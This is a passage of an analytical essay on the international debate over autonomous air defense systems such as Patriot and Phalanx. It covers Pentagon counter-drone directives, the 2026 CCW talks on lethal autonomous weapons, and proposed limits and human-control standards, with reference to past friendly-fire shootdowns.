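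Hegseth has tried to shorten the delays. In a memo of 28 September 2026, he told reviewers to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). He also sought to cut the time for one approval, the authority to operate tested systems, from months to days or weeks. In a corrected memo of 5 November, he told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force, JIATF-401, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

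The attack on Tower 22 shows why inaction should count as a risk. But a reviewer who must report every refusal has a reason to approve doubtful requests, unless approvals that endanger friendly aircraft are equally visible. In the formula, the reporting rule draws attention to L, the loss from an attack that gets through, but not to F, the loss from firing by mistake.

The September memo also makes the task force a repository for hazard assessments and approved safety measures that weapon safety reviews can share, which could help with F. In 2003, a warning about false missile tracks never reached the Patriot units in Kuwait. A repository could pass on warnings like that one if units also had to report mistaken identifications and near misses.

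## Air defense in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive binds only the US military. The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

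The CCW works by consensus, so a single party can block a new rule. It has passed no new law on weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

The UN General Assembly decides by vote. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India among the four. A second passed a year later by 166 to 3 and led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. The resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can produce a treaty without consensus. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after a consensus conference had failed. However, the states with the most advanced weapons may not join such a treaty. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*,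 Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive. South Africa, which wants a treaty, also warned against moving the talks out of the CCW.

### Where the talks stand

On 4 September 2026, the expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a future instrument but left open whether it would be binding. The CCW's review conference had to decide in November what to do with the elements.

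That conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces two accounts of the outcome. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument as a significant step forward. Swissinfo reported that diplomats had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, which nearly 100 countries had supported. Both accounts are accurate, because the mandate asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically limits automatic fire by an air defense system.

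The Guardian attributed the failure to Russian objections, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names both Russia and the United States. Russia told the September meeting that existing law is enough, that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States praised the elements and asked for several more years of technical work on how existing law applies, with more sessions each year and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

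China supports developing rules within the CCW but asked in September only for a mandate that everyone could accept. Its 2022 working paper listed the extreme features of weapons it considered unacceptable, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. Patriot and Phalanx crews can switch off automatic fire, so a ban on weapons with all those features would not cover either system. India endorsed the elements and wanted more time for deliberation, but it opposed stigmatizing new technology or creating parallel rules elsewhere.

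According to Bot Mutiny, the leading advocates of a binding treaty were Mexico, Brazil, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, which wanted to negotiate it within a year. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would resolve nothing. France preferred negotiations but was ready to accept less to keep consensus. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is just over half of the UN's 193 members, but under the consensus rule a single objection can block a decision.

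### Is a Patriot battery covered?

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still fits this description if an operator has set the target parameters.

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained the September version before its adoption. According to a United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for or its primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them. This choice matters for air defense because a definition based on purpose could have excluded any system built to protect a ship or a base.

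Patriot can fire automatically, so on the chair's reading it falls within the definition. The definition makes an exception for specific targets, or a specific group of targets, chosen by the people carrying out the attack. As in the Pentagon's directive, a particular enemy formation would qualify but a general class of targets would not. An Aegis doctrine statement describes a class of targets, so it doesn't take the ship's system outside the definition.

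The exception may cover Patriot in semi-automatic mode, where an operator orders each engagement. Delegations disagreed about how much a person has to decide. One objected to draft wording, recorded in another United Nations transcript, that would have required people to choose when to fire as well as the target. Under that wording, a weapon that timed its own shot would be autonomous even if a person had chosen the target. The delegation thought only the choice of target mattered. The Tornado case suggests a problem with both versions, since a person can choose a target while relying entirely on the software's label.

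States that oppose restrictions on air defenses can still argue their case. The December 2025 draft allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later. Türkiye said for the record in September that it understood the text to permit autonomous self-protection within parameters that a person has authorized, and not to require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. A ship's gun in automatic mode fits Türkiye's description well.

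### The proposed limits on automatic fire

Any limit on automatic fire also limits default permission to fire. The expert group's 2023 report called for limits on target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The December 2025 draft listed limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. It would also require either that operators can deactivate the weapon in time or that the weapon can disable itself.

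Applied to a Patriot battery and a Phalanx gun, the limits could look like this:

| Limit | Patriot battery | Phalanx gun |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Automatic fire at ballistic missiles, consent for aircraft | Fast objects closing on the ship |
| Area | Defended zones and radar sectors | Firing sectors that exclude nearby ships |
| Duration | Automatic mode only during a missile alert | Automatic fire only while an attack is likely |
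| Number of engagements | A set number of launches, which the crew can renew | A set number of bursts, which the crew can renew |
| Switching off | Change of mode, "hold fire", or abort in flight | Break off firing; rounds in the air continue |

The limit on target types doesn't protect an aircraft that the system has mislabeled as a permitted target. A battery restricted to ballistic missiles would still have fired on the Navy F/A-18, because its track was labeled a ballistic missile. Phalanx doesn't identify its targets, so its limit has to rest on measurements such as speed and direction.

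Limits on the area a weapon can fire into help protect aircraft even when a target is mislabeled. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado hit it 25 kilometers away, while stray Phalanx rounds travel at most 5.5 kilometers. A circle with the larger radius has about 21 times the area, so a mistaken default puts far more aircraft in danger with Patriot. A commander can shrink a Patriot's automatic zone, but that leaves less time to fire a second interceptor if the first misses.

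Limiting how long automatic mode stays on reduces the number of friendly flights exposed to its errors. Suppose 60 friendly flights pass a battery every hour, and the software mislabels one in 1,000 as a missile. If automatic mode stays on for 30 days, 43,200 flights pass and about 43 false labels are expected. If the crew uses it only during ten hours of missile alerts, 600 flights pass and the expected number is 0.6. The reduction is smaller if attacks bring more friendly jets into the air, as happened around the Gettysburg.

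The value of a cap on engagements depends on how reliable the alarms are. At the same error rate, about 41 of the 50 missile alarms in the 2003 war would have been false. If a battery fired at every alarm, a cap of five engagements would cut the expected number of wrongful engagements from 41 to about four, although the battery would also miss most of the real missiles. In a saturation attack, where nearly every alarm is real, the same cap would let 45 of 50 missiles through unless someone renewed it.

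Renewal makes the cap more practical because the operator can approve a group of launches at once. In the earlier example of six missiles arriving together, the operator had time for only three approvals. If each approval covered three launches, two approvals would be enough.

The requirement that weapons can be switched off is the most open to interpretation, since the draft sets no time limit for doing so. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case could have aborted the interceptors, but probably had less than ten seconds to do it. Phalanx rounds can't be recalled, although the gun's land-based version, C-RAM, fires rounds that destroy themselves in flight. Under the draft, self-destruction is an acceptable alternative to deactivation by an operator. It limits the damage from a shot but doesn't let anyone correct the decision to fire.

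These limits may not all have survived the final negotiation. Panama regretted that the adopted report lacked some of the guidance on applying human judgment and control in practice, and France said it also lacked limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) adds that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. For air defense, removing the reference to reliability matters most, because limits on time and area reduce the number of friendly aircraft at risk of being misidentified but don't make identification more accurate.

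The final text also covers only international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), while earlier drafts referred to international law in general. Humanitarian law protects civilians and fighters who are wounded or surrendering, but it does not generally protect a country's pilots from their own side. The shootdowns of Flight 655 and Flight 752 raise questions under its rules on protecting civilians, but those of the Tornado, the F/A-18 and the Super Hornet mostly do not. Even the December 2025 draft required states to investigate only incidents that might involve violations of humanitarian law, so it would not have required anyone to report the false missile tracks that Patriot crews saw before the 2003 accidents.

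### What the Red Cross would ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the law of armed conflict, wants a binding treaty with two additions. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people, and restricting all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

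The second proposal depends on how reliably an object's type indicates that it may be attacked. A bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target because of how they are using it, and it stops being one when they get off. An autonomous weapon programmed to attack that type of bus may hit it after it has returned to civilian use. A ballistic missile has no civilian use, so its type is a more reliable indication that it may be attacked.

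Under these rules, both systems in the table, Patriot and Phalanx, could lawfully fire automatically at incoming missiles, provided the other limits were met. Automatic fire at enemy fighters would apparently be lawful too, since the target profile would represent a military aircraft and not the person inside it. The ban on anti-personnel weapons therefore does not by itself protect people in aircraft. An airliner is protected as a civilian object, but only if the system can identify it as one.

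Small drones are a harder case. A commercial quadcopter carrying explosives looks much like one flown by a journalist. If the armed quadcopter counts as a military objective because of its use, the ICRC's wording would forbid a base from firing at it automatically. If the explosives make it a weapon by nature, the wording permits the shot, but the gun's sensors may not be able to distinguish it from an unarmed drone. A treaty that adopted this restriction would need to specify which reading applies, because drones are among the targets that defenders most want to engage automatically.

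The ICRC also asked states to keep the requirements that systems be tested in realistic and variable conditions, and that they identify, select and engage targets with adequate predictability and reliability. Those requirements address the Patriot accidents more directly than either of the ICRC's two additions, because Patriot was already meant to be firing at missiles.

### What counts as meaningful human control

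Campaigners and many states call for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organization Article 36 introduced in 2013. The phrase was meant to rule out nominal control, such as that of an operator who approves every recommendation without the information or time to judge it. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the review conference, uses the phrase in its appeal to states.

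The December 2025 draft instead called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and delegates described the adopted text as requiring control and human judgment. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a discussion at the September session whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". What would count as failing the standard matters more than the change of adjective. If a battalion and its battery are both in automatic mode, a supporter of "context-appropriate" control can say that commanders exercised it when they chose the mode. Someone who favors "meaningful" control can ask whether anyone at the console could have recognized a bad target and stopped the shot, and only this second standard can be tested on a crew.

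### Have air defenses lowered the standard?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts put air defense at the center of this argument in their 2021 study, *Meaning-less Human Control*. They used public sources to catalogue 28 air defense systems, noting which tasks each system automates and which it leaves to the operator. They then examined well-known failures, including those of the Vincennes and the Patriots in Iraq, to see what the operators could understand and do.

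Bode and Watts conclude that automation has left operators with a small but extremely difficult role. Operators do little most of the time, but in a crisis they have only seconds to decide whether the machine is right. States have fielded such systems for decades without much public debate about whether this is enough human control. In Bode and Watts's view, that practice has become a norm, and it requires less human control than the standard diplomats are discussing for future weapons.

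Air defenses were part of the diplomatic debate long before this study. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting, includes presentations on C-RAM and on missile and rocket defenses. States can also use these examples to argue that a new treaty is unnecessary because militaries have kept automatic weapons under acceptable control for decades.

The accident record supports the first half of Bode and Watts's argument, about the operator's role. Patriot crews in 2003 had too little training and evidence to challenge the system's labels, and later tests found the same weakness. But a catalogue built from public sources shows what systems can do, not how often crews use their automatic modes, and accidents don't show how often operators correctly stopped a shot. Neither can establish the second half of the argument, that air defense practice changed what states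 consider acceptable for other weapons.

To show that air defenses lowered the standard for human control, one would need evidence that states cite them when defending weaker rules and then adopt those rules. Türkiye's statement on self-protection is modest evidence of the first. The September definition is evidence against the claim, since the group chose not to exempt systems because of their purpose. The Air Force's ban on Patriot fire after the F/A-18's loss also shows that a military can tighten control after accidents, though the ban moved the decision to a higher headquarters and did not give operators a better basis for judgment. It is also unclear whether there was a higher standard to lower, since landmines and some naval mines had no operator choosing individual targets long before Patriot existed.

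### Three replies from defenders of air defense

Defenders reply first that these systems mostly shoot at objects. That is true of Phalanx, and of Patriot against ballistic missiles, and it is a good reason to treat them differently from a weapon that targets people. But in the accidents, crews and systems mistook crewed aircraft for missiles: a Tornado, an F/A-18 and a Super Hornet. Intending to hit only objects does not protect the people inside a misidentified aircraft.

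The second reply is that the mission is defensive. A defensive weapon reacts to something approaching a known place, which narrows the area and time in which it can fire. But a defensive purpose can also widen the permission to fire, as the self-defense rule did in the Tornado's case. The crew that shot down Flight 655 also believed they were defending their ship. The useful part of this reply is the limit on area and time, which a treaty can require directly.

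The strongest reply to Bode and Watts's argument is that people cannot consider each of dozens of missiles in the seconds available during a saturation attack. Their argument doesn't remove this limit, and a treaty that ignored it would probably lose the support of states that depend on these systems. The limit justifies automatic fire during such an attack, but not leaving the same mode on during a quiet night over Iraq, when friendly flights outnumbered missiles by thousands to one.

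There are also fewer documented cases of automatic fire than the debate sometimes suggests. Of the fatal shootdowns described here, only the loss of the F/A-18 has evidence that clearly favors an automatic launch. People fired at Flights 655 and 752, and probably at the Tornado. A ban on automatic fire would not have prevented most of those deaths, while a rule requiring evidence beyond the system's label might have prevented several. This favors Bode and Watts's emphasis on what operators understand over any definition based only on whether a person or the system fires.

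### Why the record is a poor guide to weapons on land

Few other objects share a ballistic missile's flight path, yet Patriot's software detected missiles where there were none. On land, an autonomous weapon would have to distinguish a soldier from a farmer carrying a tool, or a fighting soldier from one who is wounded or trying to surrender. Speed and altitude don't help with these distinctions, and civilians carry no transponder. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could be used against people without a significant risk of violating the law. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, again argues for a specific ban.

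Vehicles fall in between. A tank is a military objective by nature, and a sensor may recognize its shape, but a truck may carry ammunition one day and food the next. Both are far slower than missiles, so the argument that nobody has time to consent is much weaker for an attack on a column of trucks than for a missile a mile from a ship. The argument is stronger when jamming cuts the link to a drone, but then the lack of time comes from the choice to send a weapon beyond reliable contact.

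Air defense error rates cannot be applied to autonomous ground weapons. Patriot's error rate depends on its radar, its software and the traffic around it, and a ground weapon would have different sensors, different targets and far more civilians nearby. The accidents are a reason to demand tests of whether operators can catch a system's misidentifications. But to estimate how often an autonomous ground weapon attacks the wrong person, states would need separate evidence from land combat, including cases where the weapon correctly held its fire.
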